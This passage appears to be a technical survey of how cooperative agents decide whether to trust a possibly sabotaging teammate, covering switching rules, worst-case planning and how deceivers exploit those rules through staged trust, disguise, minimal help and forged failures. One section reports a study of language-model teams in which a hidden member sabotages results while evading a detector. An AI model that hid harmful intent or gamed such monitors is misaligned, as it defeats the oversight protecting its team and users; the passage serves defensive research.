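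In the Joint-or-Solo game, training on worst-case payoff would lead to a very different policy from training on regret. If the training partners are a reliable teammate and a saboteur, the highest payoff the agent can guarantee is 400, and it can do so only by playing Solo from the first round. That policy has a regret of 550 points with the reliable teammate. The five-round test has a regret of at most 17.4 points with either partner, so training on regret would favour testing the teammate first. A single trained policy can base its actions on earlier rounds, so it can learn to switch without a separate trigger.

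Villin and colleagues tested both versions in two games. The first was a three-round Prisoner's Dilemma with nine training partners. Each player earned 4 points a round if both cooperated and 1 if both defected, while a lone defector earned 5 and its partner 0. The second was Collaborative Cooking, in which two players earned 20 points for each soup they delivered. The table shows results with partners that the agent had not met in training.

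| Training method | Dilemma: average payoff | Dilemma: worst payoff | Dilemma: largest regret | Cooking: average payoff | Cooking: worst payoff | Cooking: largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case payoff | 8.34 | 3.00 | 9.00 | 195.7 | 66.0 | 266.4 |
| Worst-case regret | 7.96 | 2.78 | 4.35 | 172.2 | 65.1 | 248.2 |
| Equal mix of partners | 8.07 | 2.48 | 5.63 | 151.4 | 33.6 | 327.1 |
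| Copies of itself only | 6.49 | 0.86 | 9.65 | 117.4 | 6.7 | 367.5 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, training on worst-case payoff had the same weakness as always playing Solo. The worst partner always defected, so training came to focus only on that partner. The agent learned to defect but did not learn how to respond to a partner that cooperated. Its largest regret was twice that of the agent trained on regret.

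In the cooking game, training on worst-case payoff did best on average, even with the training partners. This is surprising, because training on an equal mix of partners should produce the policy with the highest average for that mix. Villin and colleagues suggest that changing the mix during training worked like a curriculum and sped up learning. To keep training from ignoring most partners, they also drew a random partner 5% of the time. Regret is harder to use in a task like this because the designer must first estimate the best response to every partner.

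Villin and colleagues varied how selfish and cautious the cooking partners were, but within ranges chosen to keep them cooperative. Their analysis of worst-case payoff also excludes teammates that can completely cancel out the agent's actions.

The theoretical guarantee for new partners is also weak. It requires each new partner to resemble a training partner, and the loss it allows grows with the square of the task's length. In the Prisoner's Dilemma test, it allows a loss of 11.25 points, but the best guaranteed payoff with the training partners was only 3. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing in that test, although the agent did well in practice.

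Minimax-Bayes training is most useful when a designer has a varied set of plausible partners but does not know how common each one is. Regret is the safer objective for an agent that may meet a saboteur, because it still rewards the agent for cooperating with everyone else.

### Combining beliefs with worst cases

Bernhard and Knoll (2020), in *Robust Stochastic Bayesian Games for Behavior Space Coverage*, use beliefs to choose between types and worst cases to allow for variation within each type. They divide all the behaviour that is physically possible into ranges and treat each range as a type. An expert might do this for drivers by the gap they want to keep from other cars. The agent then values an action x as

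value of x = Σ_θ Pr(θ | H) × [min over a in A(θ) of Q(x, a)],

where A(θ) contains the actions that type θ might take, and Q(x, a) is the expected future reward if the agent does x and the other player does a. This is the HBA calculation with the average over the other player's actions replaced by the worst one.

To apply the idea to the Joint-or-Solo game, let the reliable type cover any teammate that helps in 85% to 99% of rounds, and the saboteur type any that helps in 0% to 20%. Joint's worst-case average is then 8.5 with the reliable type and 0 with the saboteur. The agent should play Joint when 8.5b is above 4, so b must be above 0.47 instead of 0.353. The higher threshold makes the agent more cautious, but it still cooperates with a teammate it believes to be reliable.

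Bernhard and Knoll tested the method in a simulation where nine agents had to pass the same crossing point at different times. Each of the other agents varied its desired gap within a hidden range. Every planner had 200 trials and the same limit on computation.

A planner that considered only the worst case usually ran out of time because it was too cautious to cross. The purely Bayesian planner crossed more often but had a few collisions. The combined planner had no collisions, and with eight or more types it succeeded significantly more often than the Bayesian one. When the hidden ranges were symmetrical, the combined planner with 16 or 32 types did as well as a Bayesian planner that knew the other agents' true behaviour. Adding types beyond 16 reduced the combined planner's success, probably because its beliefs became less stable.

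Part of the combined planner's advantage was computational, because it looks for each agent's worst action separately, while a Bayesian planner has to sample many combinations of the other agents' possible actions. With more computing time, the Bayesian planner might catch up.

The benefit was much smaller in a more realistic lane-changing test, where the combined planner succeeded only slightly more often than the Bayesian one. The other drivers differed in five ways, but the planners modelled only one or two of these, such as preferred speed. With just 50 search steps, only the combined planner avoided collisions.

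This approach suits brief encounters where an expert knows the physical limits of behaviour but the agent has only seconds to observe it. A saboteur could still mislead the agent about which type it faces. The worst-case calculation limits the harm only if the agent gives enough weight to the type that includes the attack.

### Planning around saboteurs without identifying them

*Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (Sun and Wang, August 2026) does not rely on beliefs about the teammates. In its model, a Byzantine team Markov decision process, a central controller announces an action for every member at each step. An unknown but fixed group of compromised members sees this plan and can secretly replace its own actions. The controller observes the reward and the next state, but not who is compromised or what anyone actually did.

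The controller looks for the plan with the best payoff under the worst replacements that the compromised members could make. It needs to know how badly each plan could turn out, but not who would be responsible, so it never excludes anyone and honest members keep contributing.

The best defence depends on what the attackers know. If they see the plan before acting, the controller gains nothing by choosing at random. If they must act without seeing it, choosing at random can be essential, as in the game where the agent and the teammate have to match left or right.

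The difficulty is that the controller learns only from attacks that actually happen. Sun and Wang define security regret as the gap between the best possible worst-case payoff and the worst-case payoff of the policies the controller used, added up over all episodes. They split it into two parts:

security regret = return regret + response gap.

Return regret is the difference between the best possible worst-case payoff and the controller's average payoff under the actual attacks. The response gap is how much worse the controller would have done under the most harmful attacks.

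The response gap can provably stay large forever. For example, a controller may have to choose between two equally good routes when a compromised teammate could block only one of them. If the teammate never blocks that route, the controller cannot find out which one is safe. Whatever its rule for choosing, there is a version of the game in which it takes the vulnerable route at least half the time. It loses nothing while the teammate holds back but stays exposed to an attack, so a good record does not prove that its policy is secure.

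Sun and Wang also present a learning algorithm whose return regret over K episodes grows roughly in proportion to

H² × S × √(A × K),

where H is the number of steps in an episode, S the number of situations and A the number of joint actions. The average regret per episode shrinks towards zero as K grows. If the attackers always do the most harm they can, the response gap is zero and the same limit applies to security regret.

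The constants make this guarantee very slow to take effect. For a one-step task with a single situation and two members who each have two actions, the stated limit on loss falls below the largest possible loss only after about five million episodes. The algorithm also relies on a planning step for which nobody has shown an efficient method, and it is supported by proofs rather than experiments.

This approach makes most sense for a centrally controlled system with a very large number of repeated tasks, where saboteurs are hard to identify and attack at full strength. An agent that controls only its own actions would need a different method. If saboteurs are easy to recognise and remove, finding and removing them should work better, because the team then no longer has to plan around the harm they could do.

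### Requiring evidence before cooperating

A trigger usually lets the agent cooperate until it has evidence against the teammate. The algorithm in *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues, 2025) instead approves a stored policy only if past data show with enough confidence that the policy meets the designer's requirements, such as avoiding collisions. If no policy qualifies, the algorithm returns "no solution", and the designer can have the agent use its fallback.

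The algorithm uses part of its recordings of earlier play with the same teammates to learn how the environment responds to actions and which known type best fits each teammate. It uses the rest to estimate how well each stored policy would have met the requirements. The agent was following other policies in those recordings, so the algorithm gives more weight to recorded actions that the stored policy would have been more likely to produce. It also uses its model of the teammates to make the estimates less noisy.

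It then calculates a cautious lower limit for each estimate and rejects any policy whose limit is too low. It picks the remaining policy with the highest expected reward. Testing more policies requires more data, because each test is another chance to approve a bad policy by luck.

A simplified version for the Joint-or-Solo game would approve Joint only with 95% confidence that it yields at least 4 points on average. With five recorded rounds, the teammate must have helped in all five. A saboteur would do this once in 100,000 attempts, but a reliable teammate would fall short 23% of the time. If the agent then played Solo for 95 rounds, it would lose 106 points on average from these refusals. With ten recorded rounds, eight successes are enough, and a reliable teammate would fall short only 1.2% of the time.

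Zorzi and colleagues tested the algorithm in three games and compared it with a method that picked the policy with the highest estimated reward.

In Chain World, three agents had to choose matching actions to advance, and policies had to meet a minimum level of agreement. The simple method chose policies that fell below that minimum in 10% to 25% of cases. The new algorithm never did, even with only 20 recorded episodes, but with that few episodes it approved a policy only about a quarter of the time.

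In a two-player version of Blackjack, the algorithm needed about 5,000 episodes before it began to approve policies, because of the game's size. In rare cases, it approved a bad policy when it had very little data and used a less strict statistical test. With a stricter test, it never approved a bad policy, but it also approved fewer good ones.

The third game, Level-Based Foraging, had more than 31,000 combinations of situation and action. The algorithm approved a reliable policy about 75% of the time with 10,000 episodes and the less strict test. The requirement was a minimum expected reward, so the simple method also stopped choosing bad policies when it had at least 5,000 episodes. The algorithm's extra caution is most valuable when a policy can earn a high reward while breaking the requirement.

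The approach is attractive when one failure could do lasting damage and the designer has plenty of recordings of the same teammates. The agent should collect these recordings in a simulator or under supervision, because it has to play Joint to collect them.

The guarantee also assumes that each teammate's choices do not depend on the agent's policy and that the teammate still behaves as it did in the recordings. If an attacker takes over the teammate afterwards, the approval is no longer valid, and the agent again needs a trigger that checks the teammate's behaviour during the task.

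## How an adversary can exploit the switching rule

A trigger determines whether the agent relies on a teammate based on that teammate's behaviour, so a saboteur that knows the trigger can behave in whatever way produces the decision it wants. It can earn trust before a betrayal, help just enough that the agent keeps relying on it, make a reliable teammate look bad, or keep the agent switching to and from its fallback policy. Every defence has drawbacks, and a defence against one of these attacks can make another easier.

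### Earning trust before a betrayal

In the Joint-or-Solo game, the five-round test cannot catch a saboteur that waits until the test is over. If the saboteur helps in the first five rounds and never again, the team earns 50 points over 100 rounds, compared with 400 for Solo. Three helpful rounds are enough to pass the test, so a saboteur that knows the rule can hold the team to 30 points.

An agent that keeps updating its belief by Bayes' rule is much harder to exploit. Old evidence slows the switch, so a saboteur that helps for ten rounds can then sabotage nine. But compared with Solo, the team gains 60 points in the helpful rounds and loses only 36 in the sabotaged ones. If every round has equal stakes, the saboteur does the most harm by failing immediately, which leaves the team 4 points behind Solo.

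A saboteur benefits from waiting if later rounds matter more. After ten helpful rounds, the nine failures outweigh the earlier gains if their stakes are more than 60/36, or about 1.67, times those of the helpful rounds. The table shows the results under three rules when the teammate helps ten times and then stops, with totals that assume equal stakes.

| The agent's rule | Failed rounds of Joint | Team's total over 100 rounds | Later stakes at which the team falls behind Solo |
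|---|---|---|---|
| Five-round test | 90 | 100 | 0.17 times the earlier stakes |
| Bayes' rule | 9 | 424 | 1.67 times |
| Bayes' rule, odds capped at 99:1 | 2 | 452 | 7.5 times |

The economics paper *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models the same problem between people, where one person must decide whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain. In its models, the second person benefits from building a reputation through reliable behaviour, and in some situations then benefits from exploiting it.

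Capping the odds limits how many failures the agent tolerates, but even one may do too much damage. In a round with ten times the usual stakes, a failure loses 40 points. The agent can apply a stricter test to such rounds and play Joint only if the teammate's earlier help has gained the team at least as much as a failure would lose. Seven helpful rounds gain 42 points, which is just enough.

The stricter test guarantees that the team does at least as well as Solo would in an important round, but it can lower the average payoff. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the teammate is a saboteur waiting for the important round. Ten helpful rounds raise that chance to about 16%, because a reliable teammate might have failed in one of them. Joint would still average 80 points in the important round, compared with 40 for Solo. The agent should choose Solo only if it puts the chance of a waiting saboteur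 above 58%, or if a failure would also do lasting damage.

A designer who controls the stakes can start low and raise them gradually. Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, analysed a repeated game in which one player advises another, and found that the stakes rise over time if the potential conflict of interest is large. If the stakes grow by a fixed percentage each round and the agent switches after two failures, a betrayal after a long run of help wipes out all the earlier gains when the growth rate is above about 58%. If the stakes double every round, the two failures lose about twice as much as the team had gained. Slow growth protects the agent, but a reliable teammate then spends many rounds on work of little value.

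*On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2026) gives a general theory of this kind of deception. The deceived player chooses its actions based only on how often the deceiver has taken each action. This is true of an agent that applies Bayes' rule without a cap while it plays Joint, because its belief depends on the number of helpful and failed rounds but not on their order. The deception bonus is the deceiver's payoff from its best sequence of actions minus its payoff from the best fixed mix of actions it could have announced in advance.

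Ahmadi and colleagues proved that this bonus can be arbitrarily large in some games and zero in others. They also measured it in randomly generated games, against a learner that always plays the best response to past play. On average, it was large in zero-sum games and consistently low in games where the players' interests could overlap. A saboteur's interests are opposed to the team's, so the zero-sum result is the relevant one.

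They also prove that finding even a roughly optimal deception against this learner is computationally intractable in general. This offers little protection in small games, however. For a teammate that can only help or not help over 100 rounds, their exact method needs a table of only about 5,000 entries.

Keeping the rule secret offers limited protection too. Ahmadi and colleagues prove that even if the deceiver knows only that the agent follows one of several rules based on a limited number of past rounds, it can learn to earn at least half of the best possible payoff, minus a loss that becomes negligible in a long game. Their proof assumes that the deceiver has a neutral action that clears the agent's memory.

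### Posing as a type the agent knows

An agent with a policy library can also be wrong about what kind of teammate it has. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) simulates this in a bargaining game. In each of 12 rounds, a sender offers a receiver a share of some money. If the receiver refuses, neither gets anything.

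The receiver's library has three types of sender. One makes random offers, so the receiver should accept any offer. The other two are selfish but offer more when the receiver refuses, so the receiver should refuse at first. A deceptive sender opens with a high offer, which a selfish sender would be very unlikely to make. The receiver concludes that the offers are random, and the deceiver then cuts them sharply. The receiver never corrects this belief, because a random sender is equally likely to make any sequence of offers. The deceiver kept 40% to 70% more than the receiver expected.

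A deceiver could use a "none of these" entry that gives every action the same probability as a disguise in the same way.

The agent could try to reason one step further than the deceiver. Bayes-ToMoP, the method in *Towards Efficient Detection and Optimal Response against Sophisticated Opponents*, does this for opponents that themselves detect and switch. It keeps the usual belief about the opponent's strategy and adds a second belief about which policy the opponent expects the agent to use. It uses the second belief to predict the opponent's next choice, and weights that prediction by a confidence value that falls when the agent starts winning less often.

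| Win rate in simulated soccer | Opponent detects and switches | Opponent switches at random | Opponent alternates between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian policy reuse | 49.8% | 99.4% | 66.3% |
| Bayes-ToMoP | 99.8% | 98.2% | 98.5% |

Bayes-ToMoP did slightly worse against the simple switchers because it took longer to recognise that they were not reasoning about it. The first column also shows that an ordinary switching rule can be exploited. The opponent there used Bayesian policy reuse and lost almost every game to a player that had modelled its rule.

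The advantage disappears when two copies of Bayes-ToMoP play each other. The theorem that an agent will identify its opponent's strategy covers only strategies already in the agent's library. All the experiments were two-player competitive games, so they did not test a saboteur inside a larger team.

Reasoning depth also has no natural limit. In models where players reason about each other's reasoning, an agent cannot correctly model anyone who reasons more deeply than it does. Alon and colleagues therefore give the receiver a way to notice that something is wrong without understanding what. For each type in the library, the receiver simulates the offers and rewards it should have seen, and rejects the type if the real record looks too unusual. If it rejects every type, it stops using its beliefs and switches to a fallback, which is the maximin policy in a zero-sum game and refusing every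 later offer in the bargaining game.

The deceiver in these simulations knew exactly how the test worked. To avoid triggering the test, the deceiver had to vary its offers and keep the receiver's total reward close to what a random sender would have given. This narrowed the gap between the two players' earnings. However, strict settings also rejected senders that really were random, and the receiver then earned less.

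Refusing every offer works as a threat because the deceiver wants money. But a saboteur wants the team to fail, so an agent that punishes it at the team's expense helps it. The fallback for a suspected saboteur therefore has to protect the team's payoff.

### Helping just enough

A saboteur can keep its place indefinitely if it knows how much help the agent requires. If it helps in 41% of rounds, Joint averages 4.1 points per round, compared with 9.5 for a team with a reliable teammate. Over 100 rounds, the saboteur takes 540 points from the team, but the agent is still right to play Joint because Solo would earn 10 points less.

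Raising the requirement to 70% would not recover those 540 points, because the saboteur would rather be caught, which leaves the team with 4 points a round, than help often enough to give it 7. The agent would also drop a clumsy teammate that helps in 60% of rounds and lose 2 points a round. A stricter requirement makes sense if the agent has a better partner to switch to. It can also work if the teammate has its own reasons to stay, such as being paid to take part.

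Uneven stakes make this attack worse. Suppose ten of the 100 rounds carry ten times the usual stakes. The saboteur helps in 41 ordinary rounds and fails in the rest, including all ten high-stakes rounds. It has still helped 41% of the time, but the team earns 410 points, while Solo would have earned 760. A trigger should therefore compare the team's payoffs with what Solo would have earned in the same rounds, as a payoff floor can, instead of counting helpful rounds.

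*Online Multiagent Learning against Memory Bounded Adversaries* (Chakraborty and Stone, 2008) shows that a player can discover such limits without knowing the rule in advance. Many learning algorithms choose their next action based on a limited number of recent rounds, or behave approximately as if they did. Another player can treat those rounds as the state in a single-agent task and learn a best response to the algorithm. Chakraborty and Stone prove that, with unlimited play, their learner finds the best response if it can always return to every possible recent history.

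In one experiment, two players who both cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma earned 3 points each, and two who both defected earned 2 each. If only one defected, the defector earned 4 and the other player earned 1. One player followed a lenient rule, cooperating as long as its opponent, a learner, had cooperated at least once in the last three rounds. Within about ten rounds, the learner discovered that it could cooperate one round in three and earn 3.67 on average. This left the lenient player with an average of 1.67, less than the 2 it could have guaranteed by always defecting. A strict rule that required cooperation in all three rounds did much better, and the learner settled on cooperating every time after about 55 rounds.

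In the Joint-or-Solo game, a lenient rule of this kind would let a saboteur hold the team to 3.33 points a round. Requiring help in at least two of the last five rounds would secure 4 points a round. Requiring help in all of the last three rounds would make the agent abandon a reliable teammate at its first failure, which comes after 20 rounds on average.

If an agent switches permanently after one failure, a saboteur cannot safely test its switching rule. This protection weakens if many teams use the same agent, because the saboteur can start over with each new team. Chakraborty and Stone built a version of their learner that reuses what it learns about one player when it meets a similar one.

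Subtle sabotage is also possible in teams of language models. *Who's the Mole?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested teams of GPT-4o-mini agents in which one member hid its intention to harm the result. A separate system looked for members whose behaviour had changed and questioned them. The models are old, so the exact figures are out of date. The table shows results for teams whose members discussed the work as equals.

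| Hidden behaviour | Accuracy lost, general knowledge | Accuracy lost, programming | Malicious members detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promoting an inferior answer | 12 points | 10 points | 74% |
| Introducing false information | 9 points | 29 points | 68% |
| Changing the question | 6 points | 33 points | 66% |
| Dragging out the discussion | 2 points | 7 points | 56% |

Xie and colleagues argue that a saboteur has to choose between doing harm and staying hidden. On general-knowledge tasks, the more harmful behaviours were easier to detect, which fits this claim. The researchers ran the detector only on those tasks, though, and the behaviour it detected most easily did far less damage in programming than the next two. The trade-off may therefore not hold elsewhere.

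Dragging out the discussion hardly affected accuracy on the general-knowledge questions, but it made the team use 68% more tokens. A trigger that tracks only accuracy would not detect the extra token use.

### Making a reliable teammate look bad

An adversary can also get the agent to abandon a helpful teammate. It might tamper with the record of what the teammate did, or falsely report a failure. In teams of language models, a false report can also steer the new plan.

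In the Joint-or-Solo game, an agent that starts with odds of 9:1 and uses Bayes' rule switches to Solo after one forged failure in the first round. If the teammate is reliable, the switch loses the team 5.5 points in each of the remaining 99 rounds, or about 545 in total. A teammate that never helps loses the team only 4 points a round compared with Solo, even if it goes undetected. An adversary that can forge a failure may therefore do more harm by discrediting a good teammate than by planting a bad one.

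The agent can allow for forgeries when it updates its belief. If it assumes that 10% of helpful rounds will look like failures, each recorded failure divides the odds by about 6 instead of 18. Starting from the 99:1 cap, the agent then needs three failures instead of two before it switches. If the teammate is a real saboteur, the agent loses 4 points in the extra round.

Occasional trials of Joint let the agent recover from a forgery, but the adversary can target the trials too. In the earlier example, a failed trial kept the agent in Solo for another 41 rounds. One forged failure during a trial would lose the team about 226 points, and about two dozen over 1,000 rounds would keep a reliable teammate out permanently. Checking failures against evidence that the adversary cannot alter, such as the agent's own sensor readings, protects the agent better but takes time.

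Detectors make such mistakes even when nobody forges anything. Between 16% and 25% of the members that Xie and colleagues' detector flagged were innocent. Removing the flagged member raised accuracy by around 10 points in several of their tests but lowered it in programming, perhaps because the team lost a useful worker. Reminding the flagged member of its role and the task usually helped less, but it raised programming accuracy by 2 to 4 points. With a detector this unreliable, it seems sensible to try a reversible response first, unless the suspect could do serious damage in the meantime.

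### Forcing repeated switches

If an agent can return to its teammate, a saboteur can keep it switching endlessly. Suppose the agent in the Joint-or-Solo game can see whether the teammate would have helped, even while it plays Solo. The agent then avoids the usual loss of evidence about its teammate when it plays Solo. But the saboteur can regain trust by being helpful whenever the agent plays Solo, then fail as soon as the agent returns to Joint.

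Under Bayes' rule, about 1.3 helpful rounds offset one failure, so the saboteur can make the agent fail in about 44 of every 100 rounds, and the team averages only 2.25 points a round. The agent also switches about 88 times. If each switch carries the 20-point penalty from the earlier example, the penalties total about 1,750 points.

Ahmadi and colleagues prove that a similar pattern can continue forever. In their example, a learner can bet on which of two actions the other player will take next, or choose a safe action with a tiny guaranteed payoff. If the other player alternates between the two actions, the learner soon starts alternating between playing safe and losing a bet, and does worse than if it had always played safe.

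The usual engineering remedy is hysteresis, or separate thresholds for leaving and returning. For example, a thermostat can turn the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21, so that small changes around 20 have no effect. Similarly, an agent might leave Joint when its belief falls below 0.353 but return only when that belief rises above 0.95.

Another remedy is a minimum dwell time, which makes the agent stay with a policy for a set number of rounds after each switch. The table compares how these remedies perform against the saboteur that helps only during Solo.

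| Rule for returning to Joint | Failed rounds per 100 | Switches per 100 | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same threshold in both directions | 44 | 88 | 2.25 |
| Return only above 0.95 | 44 | 44 | 2.25 |
| At least 20 rounds of Solo, with odds capped at 99:1 | 9 | 9 | 3.64 |
| Never return | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Hysteresis halves the number of switches but does not reduce the number of failures. The saboteur has to help for longer before the agent relies on it again, but the agent then trusts it more and tolerates two failures instead of one. The dwell time works better because the cap stops the saboteur from building trust during the 20 rounds. Without the cap, the saboteur would gain enough trust in those rounds for the agent to tolerate about 16 failures. The agent can also give less weight to help it sees during Solo, since a saboteur loses nothing by helping then.

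The dwell time should apply only to Solo, because a minimum stay in Joint would guarantee the saboteur that many rounds of sabotage. Likewise, the safest rule for a car is to let it leave the cooperative mode at any time but make it wait before closing the gap again.

The agent can also double the dwell time after each return that fails. With dwell times of 20, 40, 80 rounds and so on, the saboteur causes 11 failures in 1,000 rounds and the team loses 44 points, compared with about 365 under a fixed dwell time of 20 rounds. But doubling also makes forged failures much more damaging. Three false alarms would keep a reliable teammate out for at least 140 rounds, and the team would lose 770 points. A designer has to judge which attack is more likely, or find a way to verify failures before lengthening the dwell time.

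These calculations assume a saboteur that follows one particular pattern. They show how the remedies work, but they do not rule out a more harmful pattern.

### Making the fallback hard to predict

Solo gives the same payoff whatever the teammate does, so the agent loses nothing if the saboteur knows it will play Solo. Many real fallbacks are less secure. Suppose a robot can work alone on either of two routes, worth 4 and 6 points, and the saboteur, its former teammate, can block one of them. If the robot always takes the better route, the saboteur blocks that route and the robot earns nothing.

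The robot can protect itself by choosing its route at random. If it takes the 4-point route with probability 0.6 and the 6-point route with probability 0.4, it averages 2.4 points whichever route the saboteur blocks, and no other probabilities guarantee a higher average. If nobody blocks a route, the robot averages 4.8 points instead of the 6 it would get by always taking the 6-point route. As with the earlier coin toss, this works only if the saboteur cannot see the choice in advance.

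The agent may also benefit from randomising its checks. If it can inspect only one round in ten, a saboteur that knows the schedule will behave well in those rounds and fail in the others. If the agent instead inspects each round with a probability of 10%, a saboteur that always fails has less than an even chance of going undetected for seven rounds. Detection may still take much longer if the agent is unlucky.

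### When healthy agents compensate

Team members may react to a bad teammate before anyone identifies it. For instance, a robot that sees another drifting towards it can move aside. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) calls such moves Cooperative Resistance. It studies teams trained to earn a high reward while keeping a separate measure of danger, the safety cost, below a limit. In its model, an attacker slightly distorts what some members observe.

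They prove that when the team is at its safety limit, the healthy members have a response that offsets a small increase in danger, provided their actions can affect the danger at all. The result concerns small changes around one situation, and it does not show that the trained policies will find this response.

The healthy members may cancel out an attack that ignores these responses. Zhu and colleagues therefore considered an attacker that assumes the healthy members will respond as well as they can when it chooses its attack. In a simulation where six agents controlled robot hands and three of them were compromised, this attacker raised the safety cost from 0 to 21.4, while the next most harmful attack raised it to 18.6. This 15% difference is smaller than the variation in the results, but the same attacker also did the most damage to teams trained with the other methods they tested.

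The team's reward meanwhile rose slightly, from 618.7 to 626.6, so a trigger based only on reward would not have fired. An agent that must stay safe needs a second trigger that responds to danger even when its payoff looks normal. Zhu and colleagues suggest comparing the predicted safety cost with the observed one and training policies to withstand distorted observations, but they did not test either defence.

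They also prove an upper limit on the extra danger in a single step. The limit is proportional to the size of the distortion and to the square of the number of compromised members. Doubling that number therefore quadruples the limit, although the actual damage may be much smaller.

A trigger based on the team's results can also fire too late if the agent keeps correcting for a bad teammate, because the results may stay acceptable until the agent can no longer keep up. Measuring how much the agent has to correct could give an earlier warning. The agent should also consider how switching affects the rest of the team, because a fallback that only protects the agent may end the corrections that were keeping the others safe.
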